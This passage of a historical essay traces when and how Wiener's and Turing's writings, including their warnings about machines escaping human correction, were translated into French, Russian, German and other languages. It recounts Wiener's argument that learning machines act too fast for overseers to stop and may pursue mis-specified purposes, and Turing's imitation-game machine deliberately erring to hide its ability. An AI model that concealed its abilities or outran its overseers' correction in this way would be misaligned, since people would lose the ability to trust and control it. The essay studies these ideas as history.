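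This indirect evidence suggests that the two editions differ mainly in emphasis, though a line-by-line comparison might still find changes in wording. Both discuss the governing machine, but the 1950 edition is openly about people who misuse machines for profit or power, while the 1954 edition is about chance and disorder.

### Dating the translations

Stahlman also claims that translators worked from the 1954 edition. That cannot be true of the earliest translations, the French and the German, which both came out in 1952. Pierre-Yves Mistoulon's French translation was published by the Paris firm Deux-Rives. The bibliography in Monoskop's *Cybernetics* gives Deux-Rives in one place and Union Générale d'Éditions in another, but Union Générale d'Éditions published the later paperbacks.

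Gertrud Walther translated the book into German as *Mensch und Menschmaschine* ("Man and Man-Machine") for the Frankfurt publisher Metzner. RelBib's library record confirms the year, and a bookseller's description on ABAA gives the 1950 book as the original. Ullstein issued a German paperback in 1958, which the ÖAW catalogue lists at 186 pages, against 211 for the Metzner edition. Smaller type or a switch to the shorter 1954 text could explain the difference.

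The table gives the first known date for each language. Dates marked "Reported" come from citations in later books and articles and need checking against a library record before anyone uses them as evidence.

| Language | First translation | English edition followed |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1952 | 1950 |
| German | 1952 | 1950 |
| Swedish | 1952 (reported) | 1950 |
| Italian | 1953 (reported) | 1950 |
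| Japanese | 1954 (reported) | Probably 1950 |
| Russian | 1958 | 1954 |
| Spanish | 1958 | Not established |
| Polish | 1960 (reported) | Not established |
| Georgian | 1961 | Probably 1954 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 1964 | Not established |
| Brazilian Portuguese | By 1968 | Not established |

The Spanish and Serbo-Croatian dates come from Monoskop's list of translations of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which names the translators as José Novo Cerro and Ljubomir Radanović. The list dates Dario Persiani's Italian version to 1966, but that is probably a reissue, since Italian scholars cite a 1953 edition of *Introduzione alla cibernetica* from the Turin publisher Einaudi. The Italian title, which means "Introduction to Cybernetics", makes it easy to mistake the book for a translation of Wiener's *Cybernetics*.

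Monoskop lists José Paulo Paes's Brazilian translation as "2nd ed., 1954/1968". 1954 is almost certainly the year of Wiener's second edition, because the translation's São Paulo publisher, Cultrix, started up only in 1956. If 1968 is the year of a second Brazilian printing, there must have been an earlier one, but its date is uncertain.

The list omits the Swedish, Japanese and Polish translations, usually cited as *Materia, maskiner, människor* (Stockholm, 1952), *Ningen kikai ron* (Tokyo, 1954) and *Cybernetyka i społeczeństwo* (Warsaw, 1960). Anyone who relied on the list alone would conclude that a Japanese or Polish writer of the 1960s had to read Wiener's book in a foreign language.

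Paris publishers later combined the two English versions in one French volume. Open Library's catalogue record for *Cybernétique et société* describes this "synoptic" text of 509 pages and lists paperbacks from 1962 and 1971, but uses the word "synoptic" only for the 1971 printing. The combined text may date from 1962, but 1971 is the safe date. If 1971 is correct, people who read only French may not have had the 1954 revisions before 1970. They would have missed little about machines, because Mistoulon's 1952 translation already gave them the 1950 text.

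### The Russian text and its preface

E. G. Panfilov's Russian translation came out in Moscow in 1958. Its editor, Ernst Kolman, was a Marxist philosopher who had defended cybernetics in a 1954 lecture, when the subject was still politically suspect. He wrote a long critical preface, which the Georgian edition of 1961 reprints. In it he objects that Wiener groups Gibbs with Freud and St Augustine. Wiener does this in his preface to the 1954 edition, so Kolman must have used that edition. Soviet readers therefore got the milder version, which omits most of Wiener's attack on American capitalism.

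It is still unclear whether the Russian text cuts or alters the warnings. Kolman's preface makes wholesale cutting unlikely. He quotes several of Wiener's statements to reject them, including one that puts Communists alongside religious believers, and he would have had little reason to answer remarks that readers could not find in the book. The Russian volume has 200 pages, about as many as the English edition of 1954, although page sizes vary. Soviet censors also had no obvious reason to remove a warning that the powerful might use machines to control everyone else.

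They had more reason to cut one paragraph in the same chapter, in which Wiener calls the Communists "our present opponents", suggests that the Russians had improved on game theory by allowing for an opponent's tiredness, and says that both sides already had a kind of governing machine. The quickest way to check whether anyone tampered with the chapter would be to compare that page with Panfilov's version.

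Even if the text is complete, Kolman told readers how to interpret it. He complained that Wiener used phrases such as "learning machines" without explanation, and warned that they could mislead many people. That casts doubt on the comparison with the genie, which depends on machines that learn. The Georgian edition also has a note at the front criticizing Wiener for failing to see capitalism as the main obstacle to science. A reader who followed this guidance would have taken the book as a warning far more about capitalists than about machines. However, the Georgian editors added that opinions on cybernetics had changed since 1958, and that some of Kolman's claims were not definitive.

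### From Paris to Boston and back

The idea of a governing machine appeared in French before it appeared in English. Dubarle introduced it in his review of *Cybernetics* on 28 December 1948, about nine weeks after the book's publication, which Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, dates to 22 October. Wiener included the idea in *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1950, and Mistoulon's French translation followed in 1952. Someone who read only French could therefore have known about the governing machine more than three years before the translation, but would have had to wait until 1952 for Wiener's use of the monkey's paw and the genie. A French story of 1951 about a computer that runs the state could have drawn entirely on Dubarle, without any influence from Wiener's book.

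Dubarle also wrote one of the *Esprit* articles of 1950 and belonged to the Paris study circle. Triclot argues that French engineers and planners adopted the idea of a governing machine without Dubarle's fears, so that in France the computer came to mean above all a tool for running organisations rationally. Louis Couffignal, who designed early French calculating machines, had modelled their internal organisation on an office full of human calculators. A French text of the 1950s in which a computer manages the economy may therefore derive from Dubarle's article but contain no warning.

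## Wiener's Cybernetics, his 1960 essay and God & Golem, Inc.

Only the second edition of *Cybernetics* contains Wiener's warning about machines that learn. Its contents page separates the 1948 text, an introduction and eight chapters, from two chapters that Wiener added in 1961, one on learning and self-reproducing machines and the other on brain waves. A foreign author who read a translation of the 1948 text therefore found a warning mainly about lost jobs and powerful owners.

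### What the 1948 text says about danger

Most of Wiener's remarks on danger come at the end of the 1948 introduction. He had realised that a fast computer could run an automatic factory, reading instruments and working the machinery with nobody on the assembly line. He argued that such machinery has most of the economic properties of slave labour, and that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept a slave's conditions. The first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, since nobody with a shovel could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected the next one to devalue the brain, at least for routine decisions, until an average person had nothing to sell that anyone would buy.

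He took this warning to the American trade unions. In a passage in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he explains that union officials knew about wages and working conditions but were unprepared for questions about the existence of labour itself. He adds that the founders of cybernetics were in a moral position that was "to say the least, not very comfortable". They could not suppress the new science, and it was bound to add to the power of people who already had too much. He saw only a very slight hope that the good would outweigh this.

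One sentence in the introduction comes closer to a takeover warning. Wiener says that the automatic factory turns the dominance of machines, which Butler had imagined as a metaphor, into an immediate and literal problem. But he immediately turns to slave labour and wages, so he seems to have meant economic dominance. A reader who knew *Erewhon* might have recognised the warning, but others would have learned Butler's name without learning how machines could come to rule, which is why Dubarle had to supply the idea of a governing machine himself. The 1948 text ends with a note on chess machines, which Wiener thought might play as well as most people, but he mentions no danger from them.

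*Cybernetics* also leaves out the literal-wish problem, although Wiener had thought of it by the following year. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, the *New York Times* asked him in 1949 for an article on the machine age. In it, he wrote that machines would do what people asked for, not what they ought to have asked for. The editor wanted him to combine two drafts, Wiener declined, and the article stayed unpublished for decades. Hardly anyone outside the newspaper and Wiener's circle could have got the idea from it.

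Pessimists Archive also attributes to this draft a sentence about weapons that win "a nominal victory on points" and destroy the country they serve. The same sentence appears almost word for word in an essay Wiener published in 1960, so Pessimists Archive probably confused the two texts. A historian who relied on its page could date the idea eleven years too early.

### A program that beat its author

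Between the two editions, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that played checkers (draughts) and improved with practice. It was the kind of learning machine Wiener had predicted in 1950. Samuel described it in IBM's research journal in July 1959, and Wiener used it as his main evidence from then on.

In Wiener's simplified account, the program gives every legal move a score:

score = (a × command) + (b × mobility) + (c × pieces)

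Command means control of squares, mobility means freedom to move, and the last term counts pieces won or lost. The program plays the move with the highest score. If the weights a, b and c never change, it plays a rigid game, and a trick that beats it once will always beat it. But from time to time the program stops playing to review past games. It counts a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a draw as perhaps one half, finds the weights that would best have matched those results, and uses them in the next game.

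Wiener gives 9, 4 and 4 as possible weights for command, mobility and pieces before such a revision, and 10, 3 and 2 after it. In an invented example, move A gains only two units of command, while move B gains one of command, one of mobility and two pieces. The old weights give A 18 points and B 21, so the program plays B. The new weights give A 20 and B 17, so it plays A. The switch came from a record of games that the programmer may never have examined, not from an instruction to prefer A.

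After 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could beat Samuel. It was still clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy at every stage. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener conceded that Samuel had been no expert to begin with, and that with some instruction and practice he could beat the program again. The result is still enough for Wiener's purpose, because Samuel should never have lost if he had foreseen everything his program would do.

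### Too fast to correct

Wiener built his later argument on this result in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, which *Science* printed on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). The paper starts from a popular belief, which Wiener rejects completely, that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. People took this to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, and so they dismissed Butler.

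Wiener grants that people may in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, but he worries about how long it takes them. Because a machine works much faster than people do, they may understand what it was doing only long after it has finished, even if it is less intelligent than they are. To use an invented example, if a machine makes a thousand decisions a second and its supervisor needs ten minutes to notice a bad one, the machine will have made another 600,000 by then. The delay may be longer with a learning machine, because its designer no longer follows many of the steps by which it reaches a decision.

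Being able to switch the machine off does not solve this. Wiener compares its owners to patients with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who fall over because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. The owners have the switch but lack the information they need to decide when to use it. In his example, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, and by the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, unsold bottles have bankrupted him.

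If people cannot correct a machine while it runs, they have to get its instructions right before they start it. Wiener says they must be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we ...". In 1950 he had already told people to examine a machine's principles before relying on its decisions. The argument from speed explains why they can't do this later.

Wiener's most serious example is nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that governments would use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may choose a policy that wins the game but destroys the country.

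Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves is less convincing. He says that owners want a slave to be intelligent and obedient, but cannot fully have both, and that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their duller Roman masters. He concludes that as machines improve, the catastrophe Butler foresaw comes nearer. But a slave who controls his master has wishes of his own, and Wiener has not shown that a machine would have any, though his examples of the bottle factory and the war game do not depend on that.

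His remedy is also harder than it sounds, because people can choose a safe purpose only if they foresee roughly where the machine's strategies will lead, and a learning machine is dangerous because it finds strategies that nobody foresaw. The officials who set up the war game would have to list in advance every result they could not accept. Wiener was right that they should try, but he doesn't explain how.

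### Samuel's reply

*Science* printed Samuel's answer on 16 September 1960, under Wiener's title with "A Refutation" added. Samuel agreed that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits and be dangerous. He pointed out that a car goes faster than its designer can run, and that accident figures show its danger. But he denied that machines were original in the sense Wiener meant. The belief that Wiener attributed to the man in the street had also been common among specialists since Charles Babbage, who designed calculating engines in the nineteenth century.

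In the central passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He said its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. He allowed that a program might one day change its own rules, and even that one machine might design a better machine, but only after someone had instructed it how to proceed. He thought the machine would never develop a will of its own, however far this went, and that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

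Wiener and Samuel could both accept the same description of the checkers program. The new weights of 10, 3 and 2 are a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, because the program derived them from an instruction to find weights that win. They are also new in Wiener's sense, because nobody chose them. The two men disagreed about whether following instructions makes a machine safe.

Samuel's reply is a good answer to the comparison with slavery and to some of Wiener's looser remarks about originality. It does not address the example of the bottle factory, which has no will and does exactly what its owner told it to do. Wiener's stories about magic depend on the same view of machines that Samuel held, since the enchanted broom that nearly drowns the sorcerer's apprentice only carries out his order to fetch water.

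A defender of Samuel could call the bottle factory an ordinary programming fault that engineers would find and fix in a trial run. That is a good answer where a failed trial does little harm, but not in a nuclear war or any other case where the damage is done before anyone notices. Samuel's position was also well supported for the machines of 1960, because his program could only play checkers. His claim that no machine could ever have a will is weaker, since it rests on a belief he stated but did not argue for, that the human will is not mechanical.

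Samuel and Wiener both kept their views. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In February 1964, a month before his death, Wiener gave U.S. News & World Report the interview published as *Machines Smarter Than Men?*. Asked whether computers might get the upper hand over people, he said there was definitely such a danger if people did not take a realistic attitude, and that the danger came mainly from intellectual laziness.

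Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, described Wiener's later concern as almost a paranoid obsession and his fears as largely unjustified. He preferred a 1952 paper in which Wiener said the danger lay in human stupidity built into machines, not in any purpose of their own. But Samuel explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he thought computers would always be far simpler than the brain, and that he could not have foreseen how fast they would improve. To that extent, Wiener had good reason to become more worried as they improved.

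The dispute could also spread a distorted version of Wiener's warning. Someone who read only Samuel's reply would have thought that Wiener mainly feared machines with a will of their own. According to Pessimists Archive, newspapers presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, which would have left much the same impression. A foreign author of the 1960s who credits Wiener with predicting that computers will rebel may have got the idea from a newspaper or from Samuel.

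### The chapter added in 1961

Wiener put most of the 1960 argument into chapter IX of the second edition of *Cybernetics*. He had often heard that learning machines bring no new danger because people can turn them off. He answered that people can do so in time only if they know that the danger point has come, and that having built the machine does not guarantee that they will know. He also returned to the checkers program, the speed of computers, the magic stories and the war game.

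The rest of the chapter is about machines that copy themselves, and is mostly mathematics. Wiener gives a simpler account in *God & Golem*. An engineer starts with a "black box", a machine whose inner workings he does not know, and a set of "white boxes", standard components that he understands. He feeds the same random electrical noise into the black box and one white box, multiplies the two outputs together and averages the result over a long time. The average shows how much of that component he needs to imitate the black box:

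weight of component k = average of (black box output × output of component k)

black box output ≈ sum of (weight of component k × output of component k)

The method works because Wiener chooses components so that the product of any two of their outputs averages zero, and no component is counted twice. If each average directly sets a dial, the white boxes together come to behave like the black box without anyone adjusting them.

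The copy will be slightly inaccurate and can be the model for another copy, so machines can inherit variations. Wiener says this is enough for a kind of evolution by natural selection. Butler's professor had to use clover and bumblebees to argue that machines reproduce, while Wiener could describe a circuit. But Wiener does not say that such machines would be dangerous. His method copies what a machine does and needs a stock of components that people have made. A foreign story about machines that breed out of control would therefore go well beyond this chapter.

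### What God & Golem, Inc. adds

*God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) is a short book about cybernetics and religion that Wiener developed from lectures at Yale in January 1962 and a seminar at Royaumont, near Paris, that summer. He asks, for example, whether God can play a real game against the Devil, whom God created, and answers partly by pointing out that Samuel lost to his own program. Wiener repeats the argument about speed and purpose but says much more about why people would hand control to machines.

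Wiener blames a type of manager and engineer whom he calls the "gadget worshiper". Such people are impatient with human unreliability and like subordinates who never answer back. Wiener gives the robots of Čapek's *R.U.R.* as one example of the servants they want. Gadget worshipers also want to avoid blame. Wiener compares them to an army that gives some members of a firing squad blank cartridges, so that none can be sure he killed the prisoner. A machine that people do not fully understand but believe to be objective serves the same purpose. Wiener expects that the official who pushes the button in an atomic war will ease his conscience in this way.

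This fills a gap in the 1960 essay, where Wiener explains why people might fail to stop a machine but not why they would let it decide so much. It also keeps the warning plausible even if the machine has no will of its own. In a hospital, for instance, control might pass to a diagnostic program because doctors who distrust it still follow it, knowing that a doctor who overrules it takes the blame for any mistake.

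Wiener also discusses "failsafe" devices, which engineers design so that a failure does no harm. A pump, for example, should break down by emptying itself rather than by exploding. He accepts that this works against a danger people already understand, but thinks it is of little use against one nobody has recognised. A danger to the whole human race could well be of that kind, he thinks, because only a very careful study of society would reveal it in time.

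Wiener offers some practical advice this time. He would not ride in an automatic car on its first trial unless it had a handle that let him take over. He suggests that an expert should correct a translating machine's work and teach it as a teacher corrects a pupil, and he thinks medical machines should help doctors with a diagnosis but not complete it alone. This advice is sensible for slow work such as translation, but it is less help with the fast machines of the 1960 essay, whose supervisors can't keep up. For those, he still says that designers must foresee every step of the process, although he explains earlier in the book that Samuel did not foresee his program's new habits.

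In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener gave the wish in "The Monkey's Paw" as a hundred pounds, which he corrected to two hundred in the 1960 essay and *God & Golem, Inc.* A foreign author who gives the figure as a hundred therefore probably took it, directly or indirectly, from the earlier book.

### Soviet readers before 1958

*Cybernetics* had no Russian translation before 1958, and Soviet libraries generally kept the English original in closed collections. Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, read it in the early 1950s in the library of a secret computer design bureau. Most people could learn about it only from attacks in the press. In April 1952 the psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky called cybernetics a "science" of obscurantists in the newspaper *Literaturnaya gazeta*. In 1953 the leading philosophy journal, *Voprosy filosofii*, printed "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", signed "Materialist".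 The critics accused Wiener of treating the brain as a calculating machine, and said that capitalists hoped to use machines to replace workers who might strike and soldiers who might refuse to fight. Soviet readers could therefore learn of the claims that machines think and take jobs, and of the idea that owners would use them to keep power. Neither the articles nor, for the most part, the book warned that machines might escape control.

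The official view changed in 1955, when *Voprosy filosofii* published a friendly account of cybernetics by Kitov and the mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Aleksei Lyapunov. After that, people who read only Russian could find an outline of the subject without the abuse. Wiener wrote for the same journal in 1961. By his own account in *God & Golem*, he argued that every generation must reassess what science does for society and criticised rigid thinking in both East and West. The editors printed a longer Marxist reply beside his article. Nothing in his description suggests that the article dealt with machines taking control.

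### Dating the translations

The table lists the two versions of *Cybernetics* separately. As before, dates marked "reported" come only from later citations, and a dash means no date is established.

| Language | *Cybernetics*, 1948 text | *Cybernetics*, 1961 chapter on learning machines | *God & Golem, Inc.* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1953 (reported) | 1968 | 1967 (reported) |
| Japanese | 1957 (reported) | 1962 (reported) | 1965 (reported) |
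| Russian | 1958 | 1963 (reported) | 1966 |
| Czech | 1960 (reported) | – | – |
| German | 1963 (reported) | 1963 (reported) | 1965 (reported) |
| Spanish | 1960 or 1971 (reports conflict) | – | 1967 |
| Romanian | – | – | 1969 |
| French | 2014 | Not before 2014 | 2000 (reported) |

A reader of the Russian *Cybernetics* in 1959 got only the passages on labour and power, the sentence about Butler and the note on chess.

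Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener* page lists only two translations of *Cybernetics*, Povarov's into Russian (1958) and Barosso's into Italian (1968). The list would mislead anyone studying an Italian author of the 1950s, since Italian scholars also cite a 1953 version from the Milan publisher Bompiani. It also omits later Russian editions. The 1963 volume is usually cited as *Novye glavy kibernetiki* ("New Chapters of Cybernetics"), a booklet of about sixty pages containing the material Wiener had added. A full Russian text of the second edition followed in 1968. If this description of the booklet is right, the 1961 chapter could be read in Russian from 1963.

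The Japanese translation of the second edition seems to have come out only a year after the original. This is plausible because Shikao Ikehara of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, usually named as one of the translators, had helped with the revision, and Wiener thanked him for it in 1961. The first German translation apparently came out in 1963 and was based on the second edition, so German readers got both parts of the book at once.

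Monoskop lists Russian, Spanish and Romanian translations of *God & Golem*, with the dates in the table. The title again complicates catalogue searches, because a search for "Golem" would find neither the Russian version, *Tvorets i robot* ("The Creator and the Robot"), nor the Japanese one, which is usually cited under a title that means "Science and God".

It is not established whether the 1960 essay appeared in another language before 1970. Lists of translated books miss four-page journal articles like this one, so the best places to look are foreign science magazines from 1960 and 1961. A translation would matter most in those two years, because the chapter in *Cybernetics* gave Japanese readers nearly the same argument from 1962, and apparently Russian readers from 1963. Scientists who read English did not need a translation, since many research libraries abroad subscribed to *Science*.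 But nobody could have taken the argument about speed and learning from the essay before the Chicago lecture, and Abe had finished his serial by then.

French readers had neither *Cybernetics* nor *God & Golem* in translation before 1970. Some could learn about Wiener's later ideas by hearing him at the Royaumont seminar in the summer of 1962. The French proceedings, published in 1965, are reported to include his talk "L'homme et la machine" ("Man and the Machine"). If that talk covers learning machines, people could have heard the argument in French at the seminar in 1962 and read it in 1965 at the earliest.

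## Turing's 1950 paper

Turing warned in 1951 that machines might take control, but foreign readers knew him mainly through his earlier paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In it, he tried to persuade readers of the philosophy journal *Mind* that a computer could think. The paper's only hints of a takeover are an ambiguous phrase about mankind's "commanding position" and an entry in the bibliography.

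### A test by conversation

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator, alone in a room, exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman he knows only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The woman tries to help him, and the man to mislead him. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before.

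Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with room for a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes of questions. The Manchester computer he was using held about 165,000 digits, so his prediction assumed roughly 6,000 times as much storage.

In a sample conversation, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds, the answer comes back as 105,621, which is a hundred too low. Turing does not point out the error, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. The machine hides its ability because its programmer has told it to, and the interrogator can lose only the game, though a novelist could easily make such deception sinister.

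### How close Turing comes to a warning

One of the nine objections Turing answers is that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot think. He calls this the "Heads in the Sand" objection and never says what the consequences would be. He traces it to a wish to believe that man is superior to the rest of creation. If man were necessarily superior, there would be "no danger of him losing his commanding position". Turing thinks intellectuals feel this wish most strongly, because they value thinking more than others do. He says consolation would be more appropriate than refutation, and suggests seeking it in the transmigration of souls.

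"Commanding" could mean that people give the orders, or only that they rank highest, as a team can have a commanding lead. Rank fits the context better, since the whole passage is about pride in human intelligence. But the joke offers consolation for losing that position, so a reader who already feared machine rule could take it as an admission that the loss will happen. Even then, the reader would learn nothing about how machines might come to rule. A translator's choice of word could support either reading. A German version that used *Herrschaft* ("rule") would sound far more like a warning than one that used *Spitzenstellung* ("top position").

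The most alarming image in the paper is an atomic pile, as nuclear reactors were then called. Turing uses it to answer Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Babbage's engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. A neutron entering a pile below a critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a larger pile the disturbance can grow until it destroys the pile. Turing thinks most human minds are below the critical size, because an idea put to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few are above it and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He asks whether a machine could be made to do the same.

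If each idea leads to r further ideas on average, the total is:

total ideas = 1 + r + r² + r³ + …

With r at 0.8, the total never exceeds 5. With r at 1.2, the fiftieth round alone produces about 9,000 ideas. (The figures are invented, since Turing gives none.)

The comparison is about originality, though a reader in 1950 would naturally have thought of the atomic bomb. The ideas multiply, but the machine that has them doesn't change or gain power over anyone. I. J. Good's later idea of an intelligence explosion also requires machines to design better machines. Turing describes part of this in his reply to a different objection, where he says that a machine may help to write its own programs, predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and alter its programs to achieve "some purpose more effectively". He expects this in the near future. He doesn't say whose purpose it would be, or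 that one improvement would make the next one easier.

### The child machine

Turing proposed writing a simple program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, partly because writing the whole program by hand would take too long. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years and discarding nothing would produce about 1.1 billion digits, roughly the amount he thought the game required.

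The teacher would use rewards and punishments to make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. These convey very little information, so the machine would also learn to take orders in a symbolic language. In one of Turing's examples, the machine accepts as established that its teacher has said "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher says is true. From these it derives the order, and it is built to then start the homework. It may also produce some orders of its own, but Turing's examples of these are about how to reason, such as preferring the faster of two methods.

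Turing compares the search for a good child machine with evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to heredity, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Butler made a similar comparison in his warning, but in his version competition forced people to keep improving their machines, whereas Turing's experimenter can reject any machine he doesn't like.

One remark in the paper could have led to a warning. Turing says that a learning machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" it, though he may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Wiener later saw this ignorance as a danger, but Turing treats it as a point in the machine's favour, because if the teacher cannot follow what the machine is doing, it makes little sense to say that it can do only what he knows how to order it to do.

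Near the end of the paper, Turing writes that we "may hope" machines will eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. At most, this implies a threat to people who do intellectual work for a living. Government and military planning are at least partly intellectual, so a reader could conclude that machines would one day do them better and end up in charge. Turing does not draw that conclusion, and goes straight on to ask whether to start with chess or with teaching a machine English.

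A determined reader could assemble most of a takeover warning from these passages. Turing says that however clever a person is, there might be a cleverer machine. He says that machines often surprise him, and that nobody could predict the replies of a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. He also expects machines to change their own programs. But he doesn't describe a machine with power over anything important. His machines answer questions, do their homework and play chess, and he notes that a machine without limbs can obey only rather intellectual orders.

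Turing may have kept quiet about machine takeover on purpose. In an introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the philosopher Jack Copeland quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who said that Turing intended the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda". Turing wanted philosophers, mathematicians and scientists to take the intelligence of computers seriously, which would have been a good reason not to frighten them. This explanation fits with the fact that he spoke more freely on the radio a few months later.

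### One line in the bibliography

The first entry in Turing's bibliography is Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, chapters 23 to 25, "The Book of the Machines". These chapters contain a complete argument that machines will come to rule mankind, but Turing doesn't mention Butler elsewhere in the paper. The other authors in the bibliography all appear in the text or a footnote, so a reader curious about Gödel's theorem or Lovelace's memoir has a reason to check the bibliography. Butler's name is easy to miss, and a translation without the bibliography would omit him entirely.

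Turing dates *Erewhon* to 1865, the year of one of Butler's earlier versions, instead of 1872. Like Wiener's hundred pounds, the mistake helps trace later authors' sources. A foreign author who dates the novel to 1865 probably took the date from Turing's bibliography or from something that drew on it.

Following the paper's reference to *Erewhon* also required a copy of the novel in a language the reader knew. Readers who knew only Russian had Turing's paper early but apparently had no translation of Butler's novel, so they would have been unable to follow the reference. French readers could read Butler but seem to have had no French version of Turing's paper before 1970.

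### Two English titles

Most of the translations are easier to trace through a reprint than through *Mind*. In 1956 James R. Newman, an American writer on mathematics, included the paper in his four-volume anthology *The World of Mathematics*. He retitled it "Can a Machine Think?" and placed it right after John von Neumann's lecture "The General and Logical Theory of Automata". The anthology was for general readers, few of whom would have read *Mind*.

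The Russian translation came out in Moscow in 1960 as a 112-page book. Beebe (2025), in *A Bibliography of Publications of Alan Mathison Turing*, gives the title as *Mozhet li mashina myslit?* ("Can a Machine Think?"). Yu. A. Danilov translated the book, and the Soviet logician Sofya Yanovskaya edited it and wrote a foreword. It includes von Neumann's lecture as a supplement. Newman's anthology uses the same title for Turing's paper and prints the lecture next to it, so the book almost certainly follows the anthology.

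Newman's reprint is therefore the first place to check for the bibliography. If he left it out, a translator who worked only from his anthology could not have restored it, and even if he kept it, each translation needs checking separately. In the Russian book, the bibliography should come at the end of Turing's text, before the von Neumann supplement. Searching there for "Erewhon" might miss the novel, because Russian critics sometimes call it *Edgin*, from the Russian for "nowhere" spelled backwards.

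The Russian text is probably not much abridged. Turing's paper takes up 28 pages in *Mind* and von Neumann's lecture is about as long, so both would fit easily, with a foreword, in a small book of 112 pages. But a sentence could be missing without a noticeable change in length, and the page count doesn't show whether Yanovskaya used her foreword to steer readers towards a particular interpretation, as Kolman did in his foreword to Wiener.

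Beebe's list also has a 1960 entry under the German title *Kann eine Maschine denken?*, which is evidently the Russian book again, with its title translated by a German cataloguer. The publisher is a state publishing house in Moscow, and the book has 112 pages and includes the von Neumann supplement. The entry could be mistaken for the German translation, which appeared seven years later.

The real German translation, *Kann eine Maschine denken?*, is usually cited as appearing in March 1967 in the eighth issue of *Kursbuch*, a West German magazine edited by the poet Hans Magnus Enzensberger. FreeSpeechPress (2024) reissued a translation under licence with the same title and names Peter Gänßler as the translator. This supports the title and translator in the usual citation but doesn't confirm the date. *Kursbuch* would have brought Turing to people interested in politics and literature, who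 were more likely than engineers to write a novel about computers.

### Versions inside anthologies

Beebe lists no translation of the paper under Turing's own name between the Russian book and a Spanish pamphlet published in Valencia in 1974. The translations reported for those years appeared in anthologies or a magazine. Beebe's entry for the English paper lists reprints from 1963 and 1992 but not the one in Newman's *The World of Mathematics*, so it would not lead readers to look for translations of that anthology.

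At least two translations of the anthology *The World of Mathematics* appeared before 1970. The Swedish edition, *Sigma*, was published in Stockholm in six volumes and is usually dated 1959 or 1960. It should contain Turing's paper, but this needs checking against the contents list. If it does, Swedish readers had the paper about as early as Russian readers. The Spanish edition, *Sigma: el mundo de las matemáticas*, was published in Barcelona in 1968 or 1969. Spanish scholars cite its sixth volume for "¿Puede pensar una máquina?", a title the Valencia pamphlet also uses. Anyone who found only the pamphlet would date the first Spanish version about five years too late, after 1970.

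| Language | Date | Title | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 1959 or 1960 (to be checked) | – | *Sigma*, Stockholm |
| Russian | 1960 | *Mozhet li mashina myslit?* | Separate book, Moscow |
| Italian | 1965 (reported) | *Macchine calcolatrici e intelligenza* | *La filosofia degli automi*, Turin |
| Hungarian | 1965 (reported) | *Számológépek és gondolkodás* | *A kibernetika klasszikusai*, Budapest |
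| German | 1967 (reported) | *Kann eine Maschine denken?* | *Kursbuch* 8 |
| Spanish | 1968 or 1969 (reported) | *¿Puede pensar una máquina?* | *Sigma*, vol. 6, Barcelona |
| Polish | 1972 | *Maszyny liczące a inteligencja* | *Maszyny matematyczne i myślenie*, Warsaw |

D. Gajkowicz's Polish translation, *Maszyny liczące a inteligencja*, appeared too late to matter for anything written before 1970. It was published in the Polish edition of an American anthology by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman. Like the Italian title, the Polish one follows the title in *Mind*, which suggests that neither translator worked from Newman, though an editor could have restored the original title. No Japanese version from before 1970 has been confirmed.

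The Italian publisher Boringhieri printed *Macchine calcolatrici e intelligenza* (Turing, 1950) in a 1986 anthology edited by Vittorio Somenzi and Roberto Cordeschi. At 27 pages, it is about as long as the original. It gives the answer to the sum as 105,721, so someone has corrected the mistake that makes Turing's example interesting. The chess problem also differs. In the original, the machine gives checkmate with a rook while its king, on e3, blocks the other king's escape. The Italian text puts the machine's king on c3, which leaves two squares free, so the move is no longer checkmate. If the 1965 version has the same error, an Italian story that repeats the faulty position almost certainly took it from there.

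### Recognising a borrowing from the paper

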